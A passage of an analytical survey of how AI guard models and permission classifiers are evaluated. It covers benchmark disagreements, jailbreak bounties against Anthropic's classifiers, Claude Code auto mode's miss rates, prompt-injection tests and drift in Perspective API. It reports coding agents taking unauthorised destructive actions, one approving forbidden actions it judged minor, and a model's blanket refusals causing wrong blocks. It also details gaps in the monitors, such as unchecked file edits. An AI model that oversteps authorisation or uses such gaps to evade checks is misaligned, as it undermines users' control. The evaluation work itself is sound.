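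One of the filters, the Shutterstock list, is a list of sexual words. Its kappa was 0.50 with both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, so those two guards agreed more closely with a word list than with Llama Guard. This doesn't prove that the two guards merely match words, because a sentence that contains a sexual word is often about sex. Part of the disagreement between guards is over what counts as harm. Among sentences that no filter flagged, more than two thirds of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property or privacy, whereas Qwen3Guard's most common categories were non-violent crime and politics.

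Stranisci and colleagues also compared flag rates by the people each sentence mentions. The figures below are percentages.

| Sentences mentioning | Sexual word list | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5 | 21.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 |
| Transgender people | 76.8 | 38.1 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| Men | 47.3 | 19.4 | 31.3 | 42.1 |
| Women | 61.4 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 56.5 |
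| Western Europeans | 46.4 | 6.5 | 26.9 | 37.9 |
| Central Americans | 99.3 | 95.9 | 65.9 | 98.7 |

They conclude that the guards over-flag transgender people, women and Central Americans. But these rates come only from sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, and the word list picked out a much larger share of the sentences about some groups than about others. A guard that ignored identity but flagged 60% of sentences containing a listed word and 5% of the rest would flag 32% of the cisgender sentences and 47% of the transgender ones, almost exactly MD-Judge's figures.

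MD-Judge may still be biased, but this comparison can't show whether it is. It also can't show how often a guard would flag an ordinary sentence about someone from Guatemala, because nearly every Central American sentence in the sample contained a word from the list. The guards flagged only about 2% to 4% of the 257,210 sentences that had passed every filter. Comparing the groups within those sentences would be a much better test.

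Two linguistics students also judged whether 500 of the sentences belonged in training data, and would have kept 91.3% of the ones that guards flagged. This isn't a false positive rate, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and because what belongs in training data is a different question from what a chatbot may write. The students' agreement with each other was also limited, with a kappa of only 0.46. Still, some of the guards' verdicts are hard to defend. For example, Qwen3Guard put a description of how to examine a wart under "unethical acts" and marked it as controversial.

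### Rankings that change with the test set

Guards and test sets define harm categories in incompatible ways, as *AprielGuard* (2025) warns, so broad comparisons usually use only two labels, safe and unsafe. Even then, the guards' ranking depends on the test set. The first four rows below come from Harsh and colleagues, who ran 14 guards on 79,331 items. The last two come from *Exstill* (2026), which presents a rival guard.

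| Test set | Measure (%) | Qwen3Guard (4B) | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harmful items caught | 100 | 92 | 81 |
| StrongREJECT | Harmful items caught | 55 | 93 | 83 |
| BeaverTails | Harmful items caught | 95 | 63 | 36 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Harmful items caught | 80 | 22 | 20 |
| ToxicChat | F1 | 83 | 51 | 74 |
| WildGuardTest | F1 | 80 | 66 | 75 |

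Qwen3Guard ranks last of the three models on StrongREJECT and first on everything else. Llama Guard 4 beats gpt-oss-safeguard in the first four rows and loses to it in the last two. The measures differ. *Exstill* also gives Qwen3Guard an advantage by using whichever of the model's strict and loose modes scores better on each test set, whereas a deployer has to choose a mode before seeing the traffic.

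Harsh and colleagues built a large benchmark, but they took 85% of its items, including every harmless one, from RealToxicityPrompts and labelled them using Perspective's scores. These items counted as harmful if the highest of their seven scores was above 0.5. The benchmark therefore largely measures how closely each guard agrees with Perspective, which is weak on veiled hate. Each score was also an average over a passage and its continuation, but the guards apparently received only the passage, so some of their "misses" may concern words in the continuation.

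Harsh and colleagues rank the guards by the share of harmful items they catch, because they consider misses more dangerous than false alarms. Qwen3Guard comes first with 84%, and gpt-oss-safeguard comes thirteenth with 25%. But Qwen3Guard's precision implies that it also flagged 46% of the harmless items, against about 7% for gpt-oss-safeguard.

These figures count Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe. If that label counts as safe, Qwen3Guard catches 47% of the harmful items, wrongly flags about 7% of the harmless ones, and drops to tenth place. It still beats gpt-oss-safeguard at a similar false positive rate, but its lead shrinks from 59 points to 22, so most of the original lead came from counting "controversial" as unsafe.

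Another problem arises when the same people build a test and a guard. In *A Multi-Perspective Benchmark and Moderation Model for Evaluating Safety and Adversarial Robustness*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2026) merged existing datasets into GuardEval, a collection with 106 categories, and trained their own guard on part of it. That guard scored 0.83 on F1 averaged over the classes, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's moderation model and 0.61 for Llama Guard 3. Training on GuardEval teaches a guard the dataset's labelling conventions as well as how to recognise harm, and the other two models did not have that training. The gap therefore probably overstates how much better the new guard would do on other tests.

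In *Safety-Flag*, Hu built a smaller but more even test, with about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks, half of them harmful. Hu ran general-purpose models and four dedicated guards on the same items. The general-purpose model Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while another, OLMo-2-7B, missed 54% of the harmful ones. The guards raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, which is better evidence for specialised training than the slur audit could provide. However, several guards missed more harm outside the areas their documentation covers. One of the seven benchmarks tests judgments about whether everyday actions are immoral, and a guard that ignores such questions may be working as its makers intended.

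General test sets also contain little specialist language, and Choi and colleagues built EXPGUARD to fill that gap. A bank choosing a guard model would learn more from a few hundred questions written by its own staff than from another large collection of abusive messages.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ran its comparison in partnership with NVIDIA. NVIDIA makes several of the guards tested, including the one documented in its *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety*. Artificial Analysis's *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* describes the analysis as independent and prints every prompt, so outsiders can check the results by running the open models themselves.

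Those prompts reflect choices that could affect the ranking. NVIDIA's guards ran with NVIDIA's own templates, but Artificial Analysis had to write a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard, ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian. ShieldGemma's policy covered more kinds of harm than the four that Google advertises. The headline score also gives equal weight to 5,083 real user prompts from ToxicChat and 450 hand-written ones from XSTest, a set designed to provoke false alarms. Each XSTest prompt therefore counts about eleven times as much as a ToxicChat prompt. The equal weighting is defensible, but a chatbot whose users rarely ask such tricky questions might do better with a different guard.

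### Whether guards need to reason

Some newer guards write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, which slows down every request. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) tested whether this improves the verdicts. Na trained two versions of the same small Llama model on 127,465 examples, each with a verdict and written reasoning. One version was trained to write the reasoning and then the verdict, and the other to give only the verdict. The first had an average F1 score of 81.35 and the second 81.42, so writing out the reasoning made almost no difference.

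Na then trained LeanGuard, a classifier with 395 million parameters that reads the text once and returns labels. LeanGuard scored 82.9, while two versions of GuardReasoner, a reasoning guard trained on the same examples, scored 82.1 at about three times LeanGuard's size and 82.5 at about eight times its size. LeanGuard needs roughly a hundredth of the computation that GuardReasoner does. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents another small classifier, which came within 1.7 points of the best average score on requests in a comparison that included guards 23 to 90 times its size.

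The difference was larger at a strict threshold. When Na allowed each model to flag only 1% of harmless items, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful ones and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. The reasoning guard's scores bunched near 0 and 1, as DeepSeek's did in *Iris Content Guard*.

Na suggests two explanations for these results: moderation doesn't require reasoning, or the test sets are too easy for reasoning to help. As evidence for the first, Na had the reasoning guard write its reasoning several times, and the majority verdict changed on only about 5% of items. That alone is weak evidence, because sound reasoning ought to reach the same conclusion every time. Na also examined the model's internal state as it wrote, which requires access to the weights. The signs of a "harmful" verdict were as strong near the beginning of the reasoning as at the end. The model seems to have reached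 its verdict early and then written a justification for it.

The second reading has support too. LeanGuard scored 81.4 with only a quarter of the training data, and 80.6 after Na deliberately corrupted 30% of the training labels. Random errors partly cancel out in a large dataset, but these results still suggest that broad cues are enough to do well. Also, if Na's test sets contain as many wrong labels as the ones checked for *Iris Content Guard*, even a guard that judged every item correctly might not score much higher than LeanGuard.

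The two readings are compatible. For short texts and fixed categories, Na's direct comparison is good evidence that reasoning isn't worth the extra computation, at least in models of the size Na tested, which were all smaller than gpt-oss-safeguard. The result also doesn't apply to guards that read a deployer's policy, since LeanGuard can't take a policy as input and would need retraining whenever the rules changed. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) includes tests of guards that read policies, with rules such as a ban on tax advice and policies that contradict what a guard learned in training. Na expects reasoning to help when a policy requires several steps, so these tests would be a good place to repeat the experiment.

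### The guard in the test and the guard in use

Everyone who downloads a guard model gets the same weights, but deployers choose how to run it. The threshold alone can change the results a lot. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested one guard on 105 harmful requests that a language model had answered.

| Ordinary chats wrongly flagged | Harmful requests caught |
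|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% |
| 1% | 24% |
| 5% | 62% |
| 10% | 68% |

Makers don't agree on a standard threshold either. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) uses 0.5 for requests and 0.8 for answers. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) builds on a guard that scores an answer piece by piece as the language model writes it. That guard flags the answer if one score reaches 0.91 or three in a row reach 0.86. A deployer who replaced that rule with a single threshold of 0.5 would get different error rates from the same weights.

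The policy matters just as much for guards that take a written policy as input. Harsh and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard a separate policy for each category of harm, while Artificial Analysis gave it a single broad policy with six worked examples, so the two studies in effect tested different guards.

Deployers may also give a guard a job it wasn't built for. *HazardAuditor* (2026) compared monitors for AI agents and found that Qwen3Guard caught 10.8% of the unsafe cases in one test of agents' behaviour, and ShieldGemma caught 1.0% in another. Neither raised any false alarms, so a deployer who looked only at precision would have seen a perfect score and not known that the guards missed most of the unsafe cases.

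NVIDIA tells deployers to run additional tests on data from their own use case. To do the same, an outsider would need to know which guard a business runs, at what threshold and under what policy. Businesses rarely publish these details. With them and a sample of labelled messages, the outsider could reproduce the guard's decisions on their own computer.

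## Adversarial tests and the makers' own figures

Most of the tests so far used a fixed set of items, but people trying to get past a gatekeeper model adjust their attempts after each verdict until something gets through. Providers therefore have people attack their models, which the industry calls red-teaming. How much the public learns from red-teaming depends largely on who does it.

### Who attacks and what they may publish

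A provider's staff can see the model's weights, training data and logs, but the company decides which of the staff's results to release. An outside firm that the provider hires can see and publish only what its contract allows.

Bounty hunters get paid only if they succeed. Most have the same access as any user, though Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) offered invited researchers up to $25,000 for breaking a classifier that the company hadn't yet released. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got answers to five questions about biological risks, under a non-disclosure agreement that covered every prompt, answer and finding. OpenAI (2026) has since made this a permanent private programme, doubled the reward and kept the agreement. Someone could win the prize without the public hearing of it, so the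 absence of a reported break isn't evidence that the safeguards held.

Unpaid researchers usually have no more access than a paying customer, but they can publish whatever they find. Government institutes can see far more, but they have let the companies report much of what they find.

### Anthropic's 2025 bounties

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes guard models that check both requests and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude generated their training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

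Anthropic tested a prototype filter by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to all ten questions on a forbidden list. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype also refused too many harmless questions. A bounty measures only whether harmful answers get through, so a filter that blocked everything would have passed this one.

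Anthropic then reworked the classifiers so that they refused less. It tested 10,000 machine-generated attacks on Claude, of which 86% worked without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which is about 19 conversations and could be chance. Attackers can try more than once, and someone who picked 50 of these attacks at random would have about a 90% chance that at least one worked with the classifiers on.

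In February 2025 Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude online for a week and let anyone try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. They earned $55,000 between them, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

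The results of the two contests are more consistent than they seem. If 1 participant in 339 can find a universal jailbreak, a group of 183 has a 58% chance of including nobody who can. This is only a rough guide because the classifiers and questions differed, but the lack of a universal jailbreak in the first contest was not strong evidence that nobody could find one. The share of people who succeed also matters less here than in most tests, because one person who finds a universal jailbreak can pass it on to everyone else.

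The demo was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough to count, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions by following them. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and then updated them.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the successor refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of real traffic. Over more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, attackers found one high-risk weakness and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic converts this to 0.005 discoveries per thousand queries, which isn't the chance that an attack will succeed, because many of the attempts were presumably steps in the search for a weakness. The attackers also spent less than half as long as the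 participants in the 2025 demo, who found their universal jailbreak only in the last two days.

### What government testers see

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes much deeper access. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several versions of the same classifiers, some of them before release. They could attack Claude with all, some or none of its protections. Anthropic also gave them design documents, a list of known weaknesses, the specific requests the classifiers should block, and the classifiers' live scores. Scores are more useful to testers than allow or deny decisions because they show how close an attempt came to the threshold. CyberScoop reports that the two organizations also had access to training data, which Anthropic's account doesn't mention.

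The government testers found several universal jailbreaks. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses, and after one discovery it redesigned the safeguards instead of fixing only that fault. The 183 participants in an earlier bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak. This suggests that good access helps more than a large number of attackers, although the two groups didn't attack identical classifiers.

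Anthropic gives no rates for any of this, so readers can't tell how many attempts the testers needed or how many harmless questions the repaired versions blocked. UK AISI confirmed it had seen non-public tools and details of the safeguards, and referred readers to the companies' posts. Staff of the US National Nuclear Security Administration also spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment before they and Anthropic began to develop safeguards together.

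### Anthropic's figures for auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented case, with figures from its maker, from firms the maker hired and from independent researchers. In auto mode, a permission classifier approves the agent's actions instead of the user. Interactive sessions now start in this mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

The classifier checks only some of the agent's actions. As Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) explains, the agent can always read and search files, because doing so can't change anything. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because programmers keep earlier versions and can review the changes. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier, which at launch was the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The classifier first gives a quick verdict and is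 instructed to block if in doubt. If that verdict is to block, it looks at the same material again and reasons before it decides. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to make a bad decision, or the commands' output, which could contain hostile text.

Anthropic tested this on ordinary actions by its employees' agents, on real cases where an agent overstepped its instructions, and on synthetic attempts to leak data.

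| | False positive rate, 10,000 ordinary actions | Miss rate, 52 real oversteps | Miss rate, 1,000 synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Even if each harmless action has only a 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, a session of 200 such actions has a 55% chance of at least one wrong block. The agent usually just tries another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops and asks the user.

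The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 cases. To find a 95% interval for the true miss rate p, we keep every value of p that is statistically compatible with the observed rate p̂:

(p̂ − p)² ≤ 1.96² × p(1 − p) / n

The gatekeeper missed 9 of 52 actions, or 17.3%. With a sample this small, the true miss rate on actions like these could be anywhere from about 9% to 30% (95% Wilson interval).

The interval accounts only for chance, and there are two reasons to think the figure makes the classifier look somewhat better than it is. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they don't include oversteps that nobody noticed. The company also used these cases during development, both to tune the first stage and to choose what the classifier reads. Classifiers normally do better on cases they were tuned on than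 on new ones.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a pull request hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic says it tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. It also concedes that the classifier may be worse for people who already check every action carefully.

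### People against the classifier

Anthropic argues that few people do check carefully. In a study it published in August 2026, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks with the agent, and at some point a clearly dangerous command replaced the one awaiting their approval. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them but not what for, and approving the command did no harm. Anthropic compared their decisions with the classifier's on the same commands. Its figures give this table:

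| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The people reviewing commands caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones, while the classifier caught 89%. The people's rate fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after they had seen 50 or more approval requests.

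A gap this large can't be chance, and it would probably remain in a more realistic test, though it might be smaller. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so they may have been more careless than a programmer whose company's database is at risk. The 89% is also less certain than 1,053 trials would suggest, because Anthropic doesn't give the number of distinct commands. If the testers all saw variants of a few commands, the study contains only a few independent tests of the classifier, although it still tests 1,053 separate people.

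The announcement gives no new false positive rate with the 89%, which matters because Anthropic had changed the classifier since March. The closest figure it gives is for Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, where about 10% of sessions contain at least one block, though some of those blocks were presumably correct.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode included a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a language model judged how serious the harm was.

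### Tests by hired firms

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had worked, along with advice. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo then retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of those that the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught.

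This is a good design, because the unseen attacks show whether the repair works beyond the examples that prompted it. The fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7% is harder to interpret, because it combines the unseen attacks with the ones Anthropic had studied. If the old version also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, halving that leaves 6%, and the new misses add 2% of the other 88%, or 1.8%, so the miss rate on unseen attacks would be about 7.8%. The announcement doesn't give the number of attacks, so we can't calculate a confidence interval. Anthropic warns that 7% isn't the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses.

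Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. It prepared 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode.

If those were 720 independent tests, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on the success rate at 3/720, or about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario are no more independent than ten rewordings of one test question. If the outcome depends only on the scenario, there were really 72 tests:

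1 − 0.05^(1/72) = 0.041, or about 4%

If the outcomes of the ten runs are only partly correlated, at 0.5, the bound is about 2.3%. Even the 4% figure applies only to new scenarios of the same kind. Trajectory Labs had refined its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, while a determined attacker would refine them against the version in use.

The result also provides very little evidence about the classifier. With auto mode off and nothing checking the agent's actions, the attacks on the three Claude models succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time, or twice in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode could therefore have prevented at most two successful attacks.

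Anthropic used the same test to compare itself with OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol, working in OpenAI's programming agent Codex with automatic review of its actions, gave way in 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%). Those 42 must have come from at least five scenarios. If they came from exactly five, chance alone would produce a split as one-sided as five to none about one time in 16. They probably came from more, so the difference is likely to be real. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that the comparison may already have been out of date when it was published, because OpenAI had by then released a new version of its automatic review.

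Anthropic chose and commissioned both firms, and it published their results in the announcement that made auto mode the default. A company has little reason to publish a comparison it has lost, so the published ones are likely to be favourable. That doesn't make these results wrong. Trajectory Labs kept its scenarios from Anthropic and refined its attacks against a Claude model, which should have made the test harder for Claude than for OpenAI's model. The bigger problem is that outsiders can't examine the scenarios or find out how many commissioned tests went unpublished.

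Simon Willison (2026), an independent developer, wrote on his weblog the day after the announcement that he fully believed auto mode was safer than asking people to approve every step. He pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. In September, *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a researcher had tricked Claude Code into running an attacker's code up to 80% of the time, and that Anthropic considered the behaviour to be by design.

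### When the request is ambiguous

The first independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), had come out in April. Ji, Li and colleagues studied what happens when nobody is attacking and the user has given a vague instruction. They wrote 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many objects they might cover, and whether they concerned a test system or a live one. Everything ran in isolated containers with imitation tools. Running the requests in auto mode cost $16.09 and took about six hours, and anyone can download the code.

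The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. A second language model labelled each one by comparing it with an answer key that listed what the agent was authorised to touch. A person checked 50 of these labels and agreed with 44.

| Actions | Unauthorised: blocked | Unauthorised: allowed | Authorised: blocked | Authorised: allowed | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
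| Seen by the classifier (160) | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| File edits that skip it (93) | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 100% | 0% |
| All (253) | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The first row is a worse result for the classifier than the 81.0% miss rate. The classifier blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised actions it checked and 31.9% of the authorised ones, so on these requests it did no better than random blocking. It did respond to risk, catching more unauthorised actions on live systems than on test systems, but its false positive rate also rose, from 9.2% to 34.8%.

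Turning auto mode on made little difference to how many tasks the agent finished safely. It finished 42 tasks (32.8%) safely with auto mode on and 38 (29.7%) with it off. Ji and colleagues ran each request once, so a difference of four tasks could easily be chance.

Anthropic's 17% and this 81.0% can still both be right. The 95% interval for the second figure runs from 73.8% to 87.4% and doesn't overlap Anthropic's 9% to 30%, so sampling error can't explain the difference. Ji and colleagues say the two rates aren't comparable and attribute the gap to the workload.

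Part of the 64-point difference between the two studies comes from actions the classifier doesn't check. It never saw 51 of the 115 misses because they were edits to files in the project folder. Leaving those edits out lowers the miss rate from 81.0% to 70.3%, which accounts for about 11 of the 64 points. The experiment's setup also contributed to these misses. The agent often couldn't find the tool it expected, so it edited the file that stood in for the real system. In most companies, deleting a line from a local file wouldn't delete anything from cloud storage. But some companies run live systems from files in a project folder, and for them the exemption is a real gap.

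Differences between the test cases account for much of the remaining gap. Anthropic used accidents noticeable enough that someone had objected. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden objects with nearly identical names next to each other, then made vague requests for them.

The two studies also defined an unauthorised action differently. Anthropic counted an action as an overstep if a person had refused or flagged it. Ji and colleagues counted it if it touched anything outside their answer key, which allowed only objects that matched the user's ticket number, ownership and environment. They describe this as a mechanical application of the limits in each request. But in some requests the user asked for "the stale jobs" without saying whose, and the key still treated other people's jobs as forbidden. A careful colleague would probably have asked before deleting them,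 but a classifier that has to answer yes or no can only guess.

### Stating the scope of authorisation

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (November 2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested how much of the problem comes from that kind of guessing. They reported results for the same 128 requests in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They recorded every action the agents submitted to their permission classifiers and found 143 that the answer key did not allow. For 132 of them, the rule that made the action unauthorised appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read.

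They added one sentence to each request stating the limits, such as permission to delete only files in the test environment that belong to a given user and component. They then resubmitted the same recorded actions.

| Product | Miss rate: original request | Miss rate: scope stated | False positive rate: original request | False positive rate: scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
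| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both error rates fell in every product, which moving a threshold can't achieve. So most of the errors on this benchmark reflect missing information about what the user wanted. That is a partial defence of the classifiers, and it means the 81.0% figure doesn't measure how well auto mode applies rules it knows.

Using a stronger model worked less well than making the request clearer. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's classifier with Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24. But Opus had refused to answer at the reasoning stage every time, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Wrong blocks on a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134, so the miss rate alone made the change look better than it was.

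Letting the classifier read the output of earlier commands didn't help either when the request was vague. Yang and colleagues ran the same procedure with nine models, and the miss rate was 58% without this output and 62% with it. Once they stated the scope, the rate was 9% without the output and 2% with it. A command to cancel a job may contain only an identifier, and the classifier can't tell whose job it is unless it can look that up. Anthropic hides the output from its classifier to protect it from hostile text, but this also leads to more misses, though only when the rules are clear.

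Some errors remained even when a classifier had the rules and detected the violation. Codex rates each action's authorisation and risk separately. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 30 actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, and approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible. A user who has forbidden an action might reasonably expect the agent not to take it, even if the harm is minor.

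The added sentence helped the agents even more than the classifiers. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks with it in the three products, no agent attempted an action outside the stated scope, so the classifiers had none to block. The share of Claude Code's tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%.

These are best-case figures because Yang and colleagues took complete, correct sentences from the answer key. Real users would have to write their own, and the experiment didn't test partial or mistaken ones. This part of the experiment also involved no attackers, since every unauthorised action came from an agent that was trying to help. A business could still act on the finding by writing down which systems and whose files its agents may touch.

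The samples were small, with only 24 unauthorised actions for Claude Code, and the classifier's decisions varied between runs. Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 actions three times, with the original requests and the default model. Claude Code missed 13 the first time, 10 the second and 16 the third.

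## Repeated measurement and version drift

Claude Code's classifier gave different verdicts on the same 24 actions even though nobody had changed it between runs. Providers also change their gatekeeper models, often without renaming them, and an audit describes only the version tested. Somebody has to repeat the test later to find out how long the audit's results hold.

### How to measure drift

Write g_t(x) for the verdict that version t of a gatekeeper model gives on an input x. Drift is the share of inputs whose verdict changes from one version to the next:

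D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_t+1(x)]

Suppose an auditor sends 4,000 harmless posts to a filter before and after an update.

| | New version blocks | New version allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version blocks | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Old version allows | 60 | 3,740 | 3,800 |
| Total | 200 | 3,800 | 4,000 |

Both versions block 200 posts, so the false positive rate is 5% before and after. But 60 posts are newly blocked and 60 newly allowed, so 120 verdicts have flipped and D is 3%. A provider that looked only at the false positive rate would miss these changes.

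The flips may also affect one group more than others. Suppose 400 of the posts are in a dialect and the old version blocked 20 of them, also 5%. If all 60 newly blocked posts are in the dialect and none of the newly allowed ones are, the overall false positive rate stays at 5%, but the rate rises to 20% for posts in the dialect and falls to 3.3% for all other posts.

Researchers call this quantity predictive churn, and it can't be calculated from accuracy alone. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of two classifiers that are 90% and 91% accurate. They disagree on only 1% of items if the better one corrects some of the other's errors and adds none of its own, but on 19% if they never make an error on the same item. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that drift can't exceed the sum of the two error rates, because when two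 allow-or-block verdicts on an item differ, one of them must be wrong. With the two 5% error rates in the earlier example, drift could be anywhere from 0% to 10%.

Measuring drift is easier than measuring error because it requires no labels, which avoids disputes over what counts as harmful. It can also take far fewer posts. An update that raises a false positive rate from 2% to 3% must flip at least 1% of the verdicts on harmless posts, and a sample of 299 such posts has a 95% chance of containing at least one flip. Distinguishing the two rates using a separate sample for each version takes about 3,820 posts per sample. The auditor still needs labels to find out whether the new verdicts are better.

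Some verdicts change between runs even when the model has not been updated. If a filter blocks a post with probability p each time, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 37.5% when p is 75%. An auditor should therefore run the whole test set twice on the same day to measure this baseline, then count only the flips beyond it in later runs as drift. Gomez and colleagues' experiment with random seeds showed that retraining can cause a lot of drift even if the provider adds no new data.

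### Perspective API, 2017 to 2026

Perspective has the best-documented history of drift among gatekeeper models. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces Perspective to a meeting between Jigsaw's developers and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. The New York Times contributed 16 million moderated comments. Websites could use Perspective's scores to warn writers, sort comments for human moderators, or publish low-scoring comments without review. In the last case, a retrained model could directly change whose comments appeared.

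*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users version numbers or letting them stay on an older version. It announced some updates in an online group but said it couldn't announce them all.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences from the web. The dataset's makers had scored the sentences with Perspective before September 2020 and split each one into a prompt and a continuation. Researchers give the prompts to a language model to test whether it will continue them offensively. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text in February 2023.

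The number of prompts scoring above 0.5, the cutoff for toxic, fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper calls this a 49% drop, though these counts give 46%. Only 232 prompts went from non-toxic to toxic, so roughly 10,300 must have gone the other way, and D was about 10.6%. Unlike in the invented example, the drift was almost entirely in one direction. A forum that kept its threshold at 0.5 would have become much more lenient without anyone there deciding it should.

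The new scores may well have been better. Many of the prompts that stopped counting as toxic contained words such as "black", "white" and "sex", and researchers had long criticised Perspective for reacting to identity words. But Pozzobon and colleagues didn't have people relabel the prompts, so we can't tell how much of the change was a correction and how much was newly missed abuse.

The retraining also affected HELM, a public benchmark that used Perspective to rank 37 language models by how much toxic text they produced. HELM's operators scored each model's answers when they added the model and then kept those scores. In April 2023 Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the stored answers at once. The scores of 13 models changed, which led to 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, although its answers were the same. Many models were nearly tied,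 so small changes in score could move a model several places. The share of text-curie-001's answers that counted as toxic fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%, and an Anthropic model dropped five places after its share rose by 0.2 percentage points.

Researchers who used Perspective to compare methods for making language models less toxic often scored their own method's output with the current version but copied other methods' scores from older papers. Newer versions tended to give lower scores, so this could make a new method look better than it was. For one method, the average worst-case toxicity score fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication, and Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement from Jigsaw that explained the drop.

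Jigsaw is closing Perspective on 31 December 2026 because, it says, AI has advanced, demand for a standalone tool has fallen and its own mission has changed. It stopped taking requests for access or higher quotas in February and isn't helping users move to another service. After the closure, nobody will be able to rescore an old dataset with Perspective to check a published result.

To find out what depending on Perspective had cost researchers, Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers.

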